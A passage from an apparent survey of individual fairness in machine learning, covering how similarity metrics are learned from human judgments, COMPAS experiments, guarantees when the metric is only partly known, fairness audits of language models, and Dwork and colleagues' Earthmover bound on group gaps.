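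The algorithm looks for the weights that make the arbiters' answers most probable. It factors K as AAᵀ, where A has r columns. Each column combines the features into one score, and the distance between two people is the Euclidean distance between their r scores. Olson and colleagues assume that r is smaller than the number of features. One reason to expect this, from Ilvento, is that an arbiter can't hold two whole college applications in mind and so probably compares a few underlying qualities, such as talent and work ethic.

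The algorithm improves A by gradient descent, repeatedly making a small change in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The loss for an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability under the current weights. At the true weights, the answer "Carla" has a loss of 0.31 and the answer "Ben" a loss of 1.31. "Carla" raises the weight on missed payments, which separate Ana from Ben, and lowers the weight on years in the job, which separate her from Carla. "Ben" changes both weights in the opposite direction, and by more, because it is less likely. At the true weights, the changes from many answers roughly cancel out.

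Gradient descent might fail or take very long from an arbitrary starting point, so Olson and colleagues first compute a rough estimate of A. For each person i, they treat everyone else as contestants in a tournament, in which j beats k if an arbiter finds j less similar to i. They then construct a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners. The share of time it spends at each contestant gives that person's squared distance from i, up to an unknown constant. The algorithm removes the constants and turns the distances into a first version of A by solving an eigenvector problem, which is why they call it a spectral start. The algorithm leaves out the tenth of people with the most extreme features.

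With n people and T steps of gradient descent, the error in the estimate of K is, with high probability, at most a constant times

e^(−T) + 1/n.

More computation quickly shrinks the first term, but shrinking the second requires data about more people. The proof requires that people's features are drawn independently from a well-behaved distribution, that the number of features stays small compared with n, and that distances aren't all nearly equal. It also assumes that arbiters answer a fixed share of all possible triplet questions, whose number grows with the cube of n.

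Olson and colleagues tested the algorithm on artificial data and on five real data sets about employment, moving house, credit card default, diabetes and crime. They simulated the arbiters' answers instead of asking people, using a random true matrix with r = 3 for each data set. The artificial data had 120 people with 20 features each. After 200 steps, the estimates were close to the true matrix in all settings.

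They then trained neural networks to be fair under the estimated metric and tested them under the true one, using two measures. For the average measure, they searched for a similar person whom the network serves worse and divided the network's loss for that person by its loss for the original one, so a value near 1 is good. The worst-pair measure is the largest ratio of treatment distance to similarity distance for any pair, which is the ratio that the Lipschitz condition limits. The table shows some of the results.

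| Data | Average, estimated metric | Average, true metric | Worst pair, estimated metric | Worst pair, true metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Employment | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Credit card default | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Crime | 1.11 | 1.18 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Artificial, mildly correlated features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 13.6 | 26.1 |

The averages agree well, but the worst pairs sometimes don't. In the last row, the bank would estimate the unequal treatment of its worst-treated pair at about half its true level. Olson and colleagues prefer the average because a tiny error in a small distance can change the worst-pair ratio a lot. That is a fair concern about measurement, but individual fairness is meant to protect every pair, and an average can hide a few badly treated people.

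### What triplet questions cost and what they leave open

Each triplet question is easy to answer. *AlignFace* (2026), a study of how people judge faces, used triplets because they make people more sensitive to small differences than ratings do and reduce response biases. In that study, 78 participants gave 8,880 answers about which of two faces was more similar to a third, and the median participant took 23 minutes, or about 12 seconds per answer. The simulations with 120 people used answers to half of all triplets, more than 840,000. At the same pace, human arbiters would need almost 2,900 hours to answer that many. The algorithm may work with far fewer answers, but the simulations don't show how many it needs.

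The answers also provide little information about the scale of the metric, which determines how much difference in treatment the Lipschitz condition allows. An arbiter who never makes mistakes would give the same triplet answers if all distances doubled. In the Bradley-Terry model, the scale comes entirely from how often arbiters are inconsistent. If the weights in the example doubled, the chance of the answer "Carla" would rise from 73% to 88%. Careful arbiters would therefore produce larger distances than careless ones who agree with them about who resembles whom, and so allow the bank to treat people more differently. Olson and colleagues' definition of fairness includes a constant that multiplies the distances, but someone still has to choose it. Ilvento uses real-valued questions to ask about the scale directly.

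Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, asks arbiters two separate questions: which pairs of people are similar, and how large a gap between similar people's scores is acceptable. Shah studied both kinds of judgment with data on criminal defendants and also showed how unanswered questions can lead to larger score changes. Suppose five people have scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and similar people's scores may differ by at most 0.05. One possible standard pairs the first person with the second and the third with the fourth, while another pairs the second with the third and the fourth with the fifth. Under either standard, no score has to change by more than 0.1. But if the bank doesn't know which standard applies and wants to satisfy both, all five people form a chain, the scores can span only 0.2, and the highest and lowest must each move by 0.4. Asking a few more similarity questions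 would settle which standard applies.

### Experiments with real judges

Most of these experiments use data about COMPAS, a tool that helps US judges make bail decisions by scoring defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica collected records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, including whether they reoffended within two years.

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, recruited 29 Americans who said they had served on a jury. They kept the answers of the 20 who passed the attention checks and took at least 45 minutes. Each participant rated how likely 200 defendants were to reoffend, on a five-point scale, and said whether each should get bail. The researchers inferred similarity from the ratings instead of asking about it directly, so a defendant rated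 2 was closer to one rated 3 than to one rated 5. They chose this method because organizations often have records of past ratings but would have to collect comparisons from scratch.

Wang and colleagues trained three standard methods for learning a Mahalanobis distance on 140 of the defendants and tested them on the other 60. The learned metrics predicted ratings only slightly better than ordinary Euclidean distance, which gives every feature the same weight, but they were clearly better at identifying which of two defendants was closer to a third. The researchers also tried one method on COMPAS's own scores. It reduced the share of wrongly ordered comparisons, which had been between 31% and 40%, by one to five percentage points. That reduction is about the size of the uncertainty they report, though they call it a large margin.

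A bigger problem is that a metric learned from these ratings describes who seems equally risky, which is not necessarily who deserves equal treatment. Participants earned ten cents for each bail decision that matched what the defendant later did and lost ten cents for each that didn't. This rewarded accurate prediction, so participants had a reason to use features they considered predictive, even if they thought using them was unfair.

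Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, showed each of 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants and asked whether the two should be treated equally. The students didn't see who had reoffended. In the full framework, people can also say that one person should do at least as well as another, which a metric can't represent because it is symmetric. Jung and colleagues trained a decision rule on the answers without recovering a metric, so their study is most informative about how much people's judgments differ.

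The trade-off between fairness and accuracy varied widely among students. Without any fairness constraints, the best rule made wrong predictions for 32% of defendants. Some students' answers allowed large reductions in unfairness with only a slight increase in this error. For others, every gain in fairness brought a proportional loss of accuracy. Answers from students who marked more pairs generally led to more error, but this explained only part of the variation. Among students who marked about 16 pairs, the error varied by nearly eight percentage points when the rule's treatment of the two people in a pair could differ by up to 30 points. Jung and colleagues also pooled all 1,432 constraints and estimated that about a quarter of them caused all the conflict with accuracy. They stress that the students weren't people affected by COMPAS and offer the study as a template for work with those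 who are.

*Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) reports an experiment that tests finished similarity functions. Crowdworkers see two defendants whom a function rates as very similar but who received very different risk scores. The workers should call the different scores unfair if the function is good, so if they often call them fair, the function has probably missed a difference that matters. Each worker sees only the features that one function uses, which lets the researchers compare functions with and without a given feature. They conclude that the function should consider age and sex but ignore race. Such a test needs only yes-or-no answers and could also check a metric that an algorithm has learned.

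The earlier studies are small. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) says that an experiment with human subjects typically needs hundreds of participants to have a chance of statistically significant results. Asking 20 jurors or 43 students many questions each can teach researchers a lot about those individuals but little about what a society would agree on.

### When arbiters disagree

The disagreement in these experiments is too large to dismiss as noise. Wang and colleagues' participants granted bail to an average of 19% of the defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, but one participant granted it to more than three quarters of such defendants and another to none.

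When arbiters disagree slightly about numbers, Ilvento suggests using the smallest distance any of them gives, a cautious choice because only overestimates threaten fairness. When they disagree widely, they should discuss why. They may know about different groups of people, they may have seen misleading data, or society may have no shared view. Ilvento would worry about a system in which arbiters never disagreed, and hopes that people will find it easier to agree about specific cases than about general principles. If the bank learns a separate submetric from each arbiter, it can add or remove arbiters later without starting again.

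Shah allows different communities to keep different standards, each with its own features, distances and acceptable gaps. Communities then don't have to compromise, but rules that apply only within a community permit a score of 0 for everyone in one community and 1 for everyone in another. To prevent this, someone must also decide how to compare people across communities, where agreement is likely to be hardest.

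### Biases that arbiters share

Fleisher raises a more serious objection, which applies even if all arbiters agree. Decades of psychological research suggest that people share systematic biases, including biases about race and gender that they aren't aware of. Supporters of learned metrics expect errors to cancel out when enough people answer, but averaging removes random errors, not errors that everybody makes. Fleisher compares this with economics, where models of rational choice failed to describe real people because their mistakes weren't random. Psychologists debate how much implicit bias matters, but prejudices that people know they have but hide would do the same damage to a metric.

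In the triplet example, suppose Carla belongs to a different racial group from Ana and Ben, and arbiters unconsciously add 2 to the squared distance between members of different groups. Ana's squared distance from Carla rises from 1 to 3, and the chance that an arbiter calls Carla more similar falls from 73% to 27%. Collecting more answers would only make the estimate of that 27% more precise. Olson and colleagues' algorithm would converge on the biased metric, and the bank could treat Ana and Carla much more differently than it should. Ilvento's protection against overestimates doesn't help either, because it only prevents overestimates of the distances as the arbiters see them. Using the smallest distance that any arbiter gives helps only if at least one of them is free of the bias.

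Ilvento proposes spot checks for bias in arbiters' judgments. An arbiter first says whether a sensitive feature, such as race, should affect a particular judgment. If the arbiter says no, other arbiters judge the same case with that feature removed or changed. If their answers differ, someone looks into the case. This would probably catch some bias, but Ilvento concedes that it is likely impossible to remove every sign of race or gender from a file. Removing information can also mislead arbiters, who sometimes need more of it. For example, they may need to know whether a student missed a year of school because of illness or suspension.

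The choice of arbiters matters for the same reason. Ilvento asks whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some arbiters and whether candidates should have to pass a test for bias, but leaves both questions to public debate. A more varied panel would make it less likely that all arbiters share a given prejudice, although members of a disadvantaged group can also hold prejudices against it.

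Fleisher's advice to add group fairness criteria is useful here because many small biases that nobody notices in single comparisons can add up to a visible gap between groups' approval rates. Such a gap gives the bank a reason to check the metric for bias, though it doesn't prove that the metric is biased. Fleisher also points to reflective equilibrium, a method in which moral philosophers test intuitions about cases against general principles and revise whichever seems less secure. A Mahalanobis metric suits this method because anyone can read its weights. If arbiters say that race is irrelevant to lending but the weights learned from their answers make it count heavily, they have to reconsider either the principle or the answers.

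## Training and checking models when the metric is only partly known

The Lipschitz condition applies to every pair of people, and a million potential borrowers form about 500 billion pairs. A bank training a model sees only a sample of these people, and arbiters can judge only some of the pairs in the sample. If the metric can take any form, the bank can infer nothing certain about the other pairs from these judgments, so no method can guarantee individual fairness for everyone. Researchers have therefore weakened the condition by averaging over sets of pairs or by tolerating a small share of violations.

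### Fairness on average over many sets of pairs

Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, assume that a panel of experts rates the distance between randomly chosen pairs of people. The ratings may be wrong as long as the errors average out. The bank also needs a collection C of comparisons, each of which is a set S of pairs. A rule f that gives person x the chance f(x) satisfies metric multifairness if, for every S in C,

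average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance.

How much this requirement protects applicants depends on C. If C contained each pair as its own set, the requirement would be individual fairness with a tolerance of τ. If C contains only the set of all pairs with one minority and one majority applicant, the protection is weak. Suppose the average distance between such applicants is 0.4 because the majority has better credit records on average. The bank may then give every majority applicant a chance 40 percentage points higher than minority applicants get, even when the majority applicant is unqualified and the minority applicant is qualified.

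To prevent this, C must contain a set that picks out the qualified members of both groups. Nobody knows beforehand which sets will do this, so Kim and colleagues propose including every set that a simple computation, such as a short decision tree, can identify. One set might contain all pairs in which neither person has missed a payment and both have held their jobs for five years. If the average distance in that set is 0.01 and τ is also 0.01, the chances of the two people in a pair differ by at most 0.02 on average. They can then differ by more than 0.1 in at most a fifth of the pairs, though the bank may still treat the people in those pairs very differently.

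The number of ratings the method needs is roughly proportional to

log(|C|/δ) / (sτ²),

where |C| is the number of comparisons, δ is the chance that the method fails, and s is the smallest share of all pairs that any comparison contains. For a million comparisons that each contain at least a tenth of the pairs, with τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 17,000 ratings, times a constant. A trillion comparisons would need less than twice as many. Small groups are more expensive. If a minority makes up a tenth of the applicants, pairs within it are only about 1% of all pairs, and protecting them takes ten times as many ratings unless the panel deliberately rates more of them.

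The training algorithm repeatedly checks whether the current rule violates any of the comparisons. If it does, the algorithm changes the rule to reduce that violation. Otherwise it changes the rule to reduce the bank's loss. The same procedure can repair a finished model's predictions without access to its training data, by looking for multifair predictions close to the original ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that an advertising platform could correct advertisers' choices in this way. The guarantee would then cover only the people whose predictions the platform corrected.

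They also prove two limits. The first is that a method using fewer ratings than a constant times log |C| can do little better than one using no ratings. The second, unlike the first, assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that a computer can evaluate quickly but can't feasibly reverse. Much of cryptography relies on them, though nobody has proved that they exist. If they do, no efficient algorithm can find nearly optimal multifair predictions for every possible collection C. Efficient training remains possible for collections whose sets a computer can quickly learn to recognize from examples.

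### Allowing a small share of violations

Rothblum and Yona (2018), in *Probably Approximately Metric-Fair Learning*, assume that the bank knows the whole metric but not its future applicants. Their approximate metric fairness requires that

Pr(|h(x) − h(x′)| > d(x, x′) + γ) ≤ α

for two people x and x′ drawn at random from the population, where h(x) is x's chance of a loan. So a share α of pairs may violate the condition, and differences up to γ above the permitted distance don't count as violations.

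With α = 0.01, a bank with 1,000 applicants may violate the condition for 4,995 of the 499,500 pairs. That is enough to mistreat five people in comparison with everyone else, since those five appear in 4,985 pairs. The condition gives larger groups more protection. Rothblum and Yona prove that if α₁ × α₂ is at least α, then at most a share α₁ of people can be treated too differently from more than a share α₂ of the population. With α = 0.01, for example, at most a tenth of people can be treated too differently from more than a tenth of the population. Unlike metric multifairness, the condition protects every sufficiently large group, including groups that no simple computation can identify, but it requires knowing the metric.

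Rothblum and Yona also show when fairness in a sample carries over to the population. The necessary number of people is proportional to

r² ln(1/δ) / (ε_α² ε_γ²),

where r measures how flexible the family of possible rules is, δ is the chance of failure, and ε_α and ε_γ are the amounts by which α and γ may be worse in the population than in the sample. Halving both amounts takes sixteen times as many people.

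Finding an accurate rule with few violations is difficult because a tiny change can turn a permitted difference into a violation. Rothblum and Yona therefore limit the average amount by which differences exceed the permitted distances. If this average is at most αγ, the difference exceeds the permitted distance by more than γ for at most a fraction α of pairs. This limit makes it possible to train linear rules efficiently. It also works for logistic rules, whose probabilities follow an S-shaped curve, but the computing time grows exponentially with the steepness of the curve.

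Requiring fairness for every pair in the population can make even an easy learning task infeasible, again assuming that one-way functions exist. Rothblum and Yona construct two metrics that no efficient algorithm can tell apart. Under one, everyone is at distance 1 from everyone else, so fairness permits a simple rule that predicts perfectly who will repay. Under the other, each person who will repay has a hidden counterpart at distance 0 who will default. A fair rule must give both the same predicted chance of repaying, so its average error is one half. An efficient algorithm that must never be unfair has to allow for hidden counterparts even when there are none, so its predictions are barely better than guesses.

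Approximate metric fairness avoids this problem because two people drawn at random are almost never counterparts. The linear program from the earlier section also avoids it, because it covers a fixed list of people and all the distances between them are known. Rothblum and Yona concede that their metrics are contrived. Their result rules out an efficient method that works for every metric, but an efficient method may exist for the kinds of metric a regulator would choose.

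### Learning from an auditor's complaints

An auditor may recognize unfair treatment without being able to quantify it. In *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018) imagine a bank that handles several applicants in each round. After each round, the auditor points out every pair that the bank has treated too differently. Suppose Ana had a 70% chance of a loan and Ben had a 40% chance. If the auditor objects, the bank learns that the distance between them under the metric is less than 0.3, but doesn't learn the exact distance.

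The bank learns the metric quickly if it acts on a candidate in the middle of the range that fits all complaints so far, because each new complaint then rules out many possibilities. But it earns the most if it acts on the most permissive metric still possible. Gillen and colleagues reconcile these goals for Mahalanobis distances, assuming that the expected profit from each applicant is linear in the applicant's features. With their method, the bank violates the condition by more than a chosen amount in only a limited number of rounds, however long it continues. The profit it loses compared with the best fair rule grows with √T, where T is the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks.

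The fairness condition applies only within a round, so two identical people who apply on different days may have very different chances. This lets the bank improve its rule without having to stay consistent with its early mistakes.

Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2020), in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, require even less of the auditor, who reports only one unfairly treated pair per round, if there is one. They don't assume that the auditor's judgments follow a particular formula, satisfy the triangle inequality or stay the same from round to round. The learner uses standard online learning methods to account for both the auditor's reports and its own prediction errors. With a method that keeps a weight for every possible rule, the number of rounds with a violation grows roughly with √T, where T is the total number of rounds.

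If applicants come from a stable population, the average of all the rules the bank has used is also approximately metric-fair. The remaining errors in α and γ shrink slowly, in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds. After 10,000 rounds this factor is 0.1, so the guarantee still allows errors of around ten percentage points, depending on constants.

A single auditor may be biased or eccentric, so Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, allows panels of auditors that change from round to round. A panel can combine its members' objections by majority vote, or by any other rule under which an extra objection never cancels a complaint. For algorithms that can handle large families of rules, Bechavod proves that violations over T rounds grow no faster than T^(3/4). If the bank sees repayment only for people it approves, as real lenders do, the bound rises to T^(5/6).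 For 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and T^(5/6) is about 2,150, compared with 100 for √T.

The auditor's job could be exhausting, because a round with 100 applicants contains 4,950 pairs and the guarantees assume that the auditor finds a violation whenever one exists. The bank also learns from unfair treatment that has already happened, so much of the harm falls on the earliest applicants.

### Training on the worst comparable applicant

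If the bank has at least a rough metric, it can search for unfair treatment during training. *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (Yurochkin, Bower and Sun, 2019) starts from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment on racial discrimination by employers. In such experiments, researchers send out matched résumés that differ in details such as the applicant's name. Yurochkin and colleagues have a computer search for the changes that hurt an applicant most.

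One metric ignores sensitive directions, which are combinations of features that shouldn't affect the decision. An expert can name these directions, or an algorithm can estimate them from data. The metric then measures ordinary distance in the remaining directions. The reason for excluding the sensitive directions doesn't justify the weights of the remaining features.

For an applicant with features xᵢ and known outcome yᵢ, the search looks for the features x that maximize

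ℓ(x, yᵢ) − λ d²(x, xᵢ),

where ℓ is the model's loss and λ is the price of moving away from the real applicant. Suppose an applicant repaid a loan and the model's loss for this applicant is 0.2. Moving the applicant to another postal code raises the loss to 0.9. The metric ignores postal codes, so the move costs nothing. Adding a missed payment raises the loss to 1.2, but at a distance of 1 and with λ = 0.5 it is worth only 0.7 after the deduction. If the search can make just one of these changes, it changes the postal code.

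Training repeats four steps:

1. The algorithm draws a small batch of real applicants.
2. For each one, it searches for the comparable person whom the model serves worst.
3. It raises λ if the average squared distance between the real and altered applicants exceeds a fixed budget, and lowers λ if the average is under the budget.
4. It adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the altered applicants, keeping the real outcomes.

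In the example, the model learns that the applicant would have repaid in either postal code, so it relies less on postal codes. The method resembles adversarial training, which makes image classifiers robust by training them on deliberately altered pictures.

This method differs from the Lipschitz condition in two ways. First, the training compares the model's output for an altered applicant with the real applicant's outcome, so a rule that refuses everybody does badly. But if the recorded outcomes are biased, the training spreads that bias to comparable people. Second, the budget applies to the average, so the method limits total unfairness without guaranteeing anything for a particular pair.

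Yurochkin and colleagues prove that the training finds a fair model if the family of models contains one that is both accurate and fair. Part of the remaining error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of applicants. Another part is proportional to the error in the metric, and adding applicants doesn't reduce it.

### Testing and certifying a finished model

The same search can test a model after training. Olson and colleagues used such a search, which they credit to Maity and colleagues, for the average measure described in the previous section. They had trained their networks with a related method, SenSeI. They generated the true metric at random, so their good results don't show that this metric would be reasonable for lending.

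A search can prove that a model is unfair by finding a violation, but a search that finds none may have missed one. Certification guarantees that there are none. For simple rules, arithmetic is enough. Suppose each missed payment lowers an applicant's chance of approval by 0.04, the rule uses no other information, and the metric counts each missed payment as a distance of 0.05. The rule is then individually fair for all possible applicants, because the difference in chance between any two of them is never larger than the distance. The certificate would fail if postal code changed the chance even slightly while the metric ignored it.

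In a neural network, the effect of a missed payment depends on the applicant's other features, so a certificate requires an upper limit on the network's response over whole ranges of inputs. Tight limits are hard to compute for large networks. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) makes certified individual fairness part of training, so the guarantee does not require a separate check of the finished network.

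Statistical certificates take less work. An inspector can take 1,000 new applicants, divide them into 500 separate pairs, and ask arbiters for the distance between the people in each pair. If the rule satisfies the condition for every pair, the inspector can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.6% of all pairs in the population violate it. The calculation requires independent pairs, so each person can appear in only one. The result certifies approximate metric fairness, with its limits for small groups, and is reliable only if the 500 distances are accurate.

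### Spreading similarity judgments through a network

*FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) also deals with partial similarity judgments, here about people or things that form a network. It uses a graph neural network, which describes each member by a list of numbers based on its own features and its neighbours'. FairExpand first trains this model to give similar descriptions to pairs already known to be similar. It then predicts further similar pairs, adds them and some random pairs to the known ones, and trains again. The main experiments repeat this 15 times.

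Salganik and colleagues tested the method on six public data sets. To measure bias, they multiplied each pair's similarity by the squared difference between the two members' descriptions and added up the results. The table compares FairExpand with InFoRM, an earlier method that here uses only the known pairs. F1 measures classification accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1, and the bias columns show the change from a network without fairness training.

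| Data | F1 without fairness | F1, InFoRM | F1, FairExpand | Bias, InFoRM | Bias, FairExpand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.78 | −75% | −91% |
| Amazon | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.81 | −86% | −91% |
| Flickr | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.42 | −91% | −99.6% |
| Pubmed | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | −27% | −32% |
| Cora | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | −34% | −27% |
| Citeseer | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.76 | +13% | −31% |

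The data sets with large reductions in bias also had a clear loss of accuracy. The three citation networks lost almost no accuracy but kept most of their bias. Salganik and colleagues combine accuracy and bias in a balance score that gives accuracy 70% of the weight, and report that FairExpand has the best score on five of the six data sets. That ranking looks doubtful, because applying their formula to their published averages puts InFoRM ahead on Coauthor, Amazon and Cora. On Cora, InFoRM matches FairExpand's accuracy and has less bias.

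The random pairs explain part of the trade-off. Without them, FairExpand's accuracy on Coauthor was 0.82 instead of 0.78, but its bias was nearly twice as high. Declaring unrelated people similar is a cautious error, like underestimating a distance, but doing it too much leads to treating everyone the same. PFR, another method in the comparison, reduced bias on Cora to zero, but its F1 was only 0.37.

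Salganik and colleagues simulated expert judgments rather than consulting experts. Following earlier studies, they computed similarity from the angle between two members' lists of features, then revealed a random sample of the most similar pairs to stand in for the judgments. Many of the "individuals" are papers or products. The experiments therefore show that a method can spread similarity judgments through a network, but nobody has argued that these judgments are a sound basis for deciding who deserves equal treatment.

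### Applications to language models

A language model outputs text rather than a probability, such as the chance of getting a loan, so applying individual fairness to it requires a way to compare answers as well as people. *Metric-Fair Prompting*, by Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), puts the fairness condition in the model's instructions and leaves the model itself unchanged. The paper tests the method on 1,273 multiple-choice questions about patients, taken from a US medical examination. A second model turns each question into a list of numbers, and the method pairs each question with the one whose list is most similar. The prompt presents the two questions together and tells the language model to base its answers on decisive clinical features and to give similar cases similar scores.

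With the language model Qwen3-14B, accuracy rose from 68% to 84%. This is a large gain, but accuracy doesn't measure how often similar patients received different answers. The instructions include the Lipschitz condition as a request, but nothing enforces it. Unlike the baseline, the method also gives the model a related question, requires it to list important features, and has it review its answers when they conflict. The comparison doesn't show which of these changes helped. Wang, Shen and colleagues justify their similarity measure by noting that similar questions often have matching correct answers. This is a good reason to expect the measure to improve accuracy, but two descriptions can be worded similarly and still differ in the one symptom that matters.

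Most audits of language models send a model two prompts that differ only in a trait such as gender or race. This amounts to setting the distance between the two users at 0, which avoids the need to build a metric over people. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) uses such pairs to study how GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-70B interact with different users. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a testing tool called CAFFE, which reports a fairness bug if the meanings of the two answers differ too much. Its developers compared three measures of textual similarity and chose the one that detected bugs most consistently with a threshold of 0.9. This criterion favours sensitive measures, which may also react to harmless differences in wording.

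Random variation makes such tests harder to interpret. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) states the requirement as an upper limit on the average difference between answers to two such prompts. But a model whose answers vary randomly can give two different answers to the same prompt. In Dwork and colleagues' framework, the treatment distance would be 0, because both answers come from the same probabilities. An auditor therefore has to send each prompt many times and check whether answers differ more between the two users than for one user. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* reduces the problem by using a setting that makes the models' answers less random.

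Setting the distance at 0 is also a moral judgment, and it isn't right for every trait. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (2025) tests for differences in how models answer different library users, then assesses whether each difference is appropriate. A more formal answer to a professor than to a student may suit their roles, while a less helpful answer to one racial group would be discrimination. An automatic test that compares only the texts can detect both differences, but a person has to decide which the metric should allow.

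## When individual fairness gives equal outcomes between groups

A bank can satisfy the Lipschitz condition for every pair of applicants and still approve far more people from one group than from another. This can happen when the metric places most members of one group far from most members of the other. Dwork and colleagues worked out the largest possible gap, which depends only on the metric and on who belongs to which group, so a regulator can calculate it before any bank builds a decision rule.

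### The largest gap between two groups

Let S be the minority, T the other applicants, and p(x) the chance that a rule gives x a loan. The bias between S and T is the largest value of

(average of p(x) over S) − (average of p(y) over T)

that any individually fair rule can produce. The definition also covers decisions with more than two outcomes. Anyone can merge all the outcomes that S receives more often than T into a single "yes". The merged rule is still fair and has the same gap.

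The bias can't exceed the Earthmover distance between the groups. To picture this distance, imagine each group as a pile of earth with a total weight of 1, spread evenly over its members. A plan h moves the first pile onto the second, where h(x, y) is the amount that goes from x in S to y in T. Everyone in S must send away their whole share, and everyone in T must receive a full share. The Earthmover distance is the smallest possible value of

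Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y),

which is the average distance the earth travels under the cheapest plan.

The proof treats the plan as a way of matching people. With 100 minority applicants and 900 others, for example, a plan could match each minority applicant with nine others. Under any plan, the difference between the two group averages equals the average difference within the matched pairs, so

gap = Σ h(x, y) · (p(x) − p(y)) ≤ Σ h(x, y) · d(x, y).

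The inequality follows from applying the Lipschitz condition to each matched pair. It holds for every plan, including the one with the smallest average distance within matched pairs, and that average is the Earthmover distance.

Under total variation distance, if no two people are more than 1 apart, some fair rule produces a gap equal to the Earthmover distance. Dwork and colleagues prove this with linear programming duality. They show that finding the fair rule with the largest gap and finding the plan that moves S onto T with the least average distance are dual problems with the same answer. The limit of 1 matters because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. If everyone in S were at distance 3 from everyone in T, the Earthmover distance would be 3, but the gap could be at most 1.

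For the relative distance, the Earthmover distance is still an upper bound, but the true maximum can be much lower. If two people are at distance 1, total variation allows their chances of an outcome to be 1 and 0, while the widest gap the relative condition allows is between 0.73 and 0.27. Dwork and colleagues left open the exact formula for this case.

A small Earthmover distance therefore guarantees near-parity under every fair rule, even one chosen by a bank that wants to discriminate. If the distance is large, some fair rule has a large gap between the groups, but others may not, since a rule that treats everyone alike has no gap. The theorem also applies to subgroups. If minority women are close to majority women under the metric, a fair rule must approve both at similar rates, which parity between the whole groups would not guarantee.

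*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) restates individual fairness using the same distance, also called Wasserstein-1 distance. A rule satisfies the condition with constant L exactly when moving a person by at most ρ shifts that person's prediction by at most Lρ. The paper derives group fairness criteria from the same general definition by changing which movements the predictions must be stable under.

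### Two clusters of borrowers

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the problem with a population in which a tenth of people belong to a minority. The metric splits everyone into two clusters according to something like a credit score. Out of every 1,000 people, the low-credit cluster contains 90 of the 100 minority members and 90 of the 900 others. A bank has two loan advertisements, one with better terms.

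Suppose people in the same cluster are at distance 0 and people in different clusters are at distance 1. The matching with the smallest total distance pairs the 10 high-credit minority members with 10 of the 90 high-credit majority members, and 10 of the 90 low-credit minority members with the 10 low-credit majority members. The other 80 minority members have to be matched across clusters, at distance 1, so the Earthmover distance is 0.8. A bank produces a gap this large if it shows the better offer to everyone in the high-credit cluster and nobody else, because 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority then see it.

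If the clusters are only 0.25 apart, the Earthmover distance falls to 0.2. If the bank shows the better offer to everyone in the high-credit cluster, it must give people in the low-credit cluster at least a 75% chance of seeing it. At exactly 75%, the offer reaches 77.5% of the minority and 97.5% of the majority.

If the bank had to satisfy exact parity as well as individual fairness, it would have to ignore creditworthiness. People in the same cluster are at distance 0 from each other, so they must all have the same chance, say q₀ in the low-credit cluster and q₁ in the high-credit one. The minority's average chance is then 0.9q₀ + 0.1q₁, and the majority's is 0.1q₀ + 0.9q₁. These are equal only if q₀ = q₁.

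Doing without parity is also risky. A bank that dislikes the minority could show the low-credit cluster an openly hostile message instead of the ordinary advertisement. This would drive away 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority. The Lipschitz condition would permit it because the bank treats everyone in the cluster alike.

### Fair affirmative action

For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose a method that guarantees parity and drops the Lipschitz condition only between members of different groups. Preferential treatment means treating the groups differently anyway, and distances between groups are often less reliable than distances within them. In outline, the method gives every minority applicant a randomly chosen stand-in from the majority:

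1. For each minority applicant, it sets up a lottery over majority applicants. Together the lotteries must cover the majority evenly, up to a tolerance ε, and similar minority applicants must have similar lotteries. Among all lotteries that qualify, the method picks those with the smallest average distance between applicants and their stand-ins.
2. It adds the bank's losses on minority applicants to the losses on their stand-ins. If Ana has a 20% chance of getting Ben as a stand-in, a fifth of the loss from approving Ana counts toward the loss from approving Ben.
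3. It solves the usual linear program for the majority alone, using the combined losses.
4. It draws a stand-in for each minority applicant and applies the stand-in's chances to that applicant.

The lotteries cover the majority evenly, so the minority as a whole gets the majority's average treatment, and the two groups have parity up to ε. The Lipschitz condition holds within the majority because the linear program enforces it. It holds within the minority because similar applicants have similar lotteries, and nothing after the draw can make their outcome distributions differ more than their lotteries do.

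The triangle inequality limits violations of individual fairness between the groups. If z is Ana's stand-in and y is any majority applicant, the rule's treatment of z and y differs by at most d(z, y), and d(z, y) ≤ d(Ana, z) + d(Ana, y). So the difference in treatment between Ana and y can exceed the permitted d(Ana, y) by at most Ana's average distance from the possible stand-ins. Averaged over the minority, the violation is no larger than the average distance from the first step, even if the average uses each minority applicant's worst comparison.

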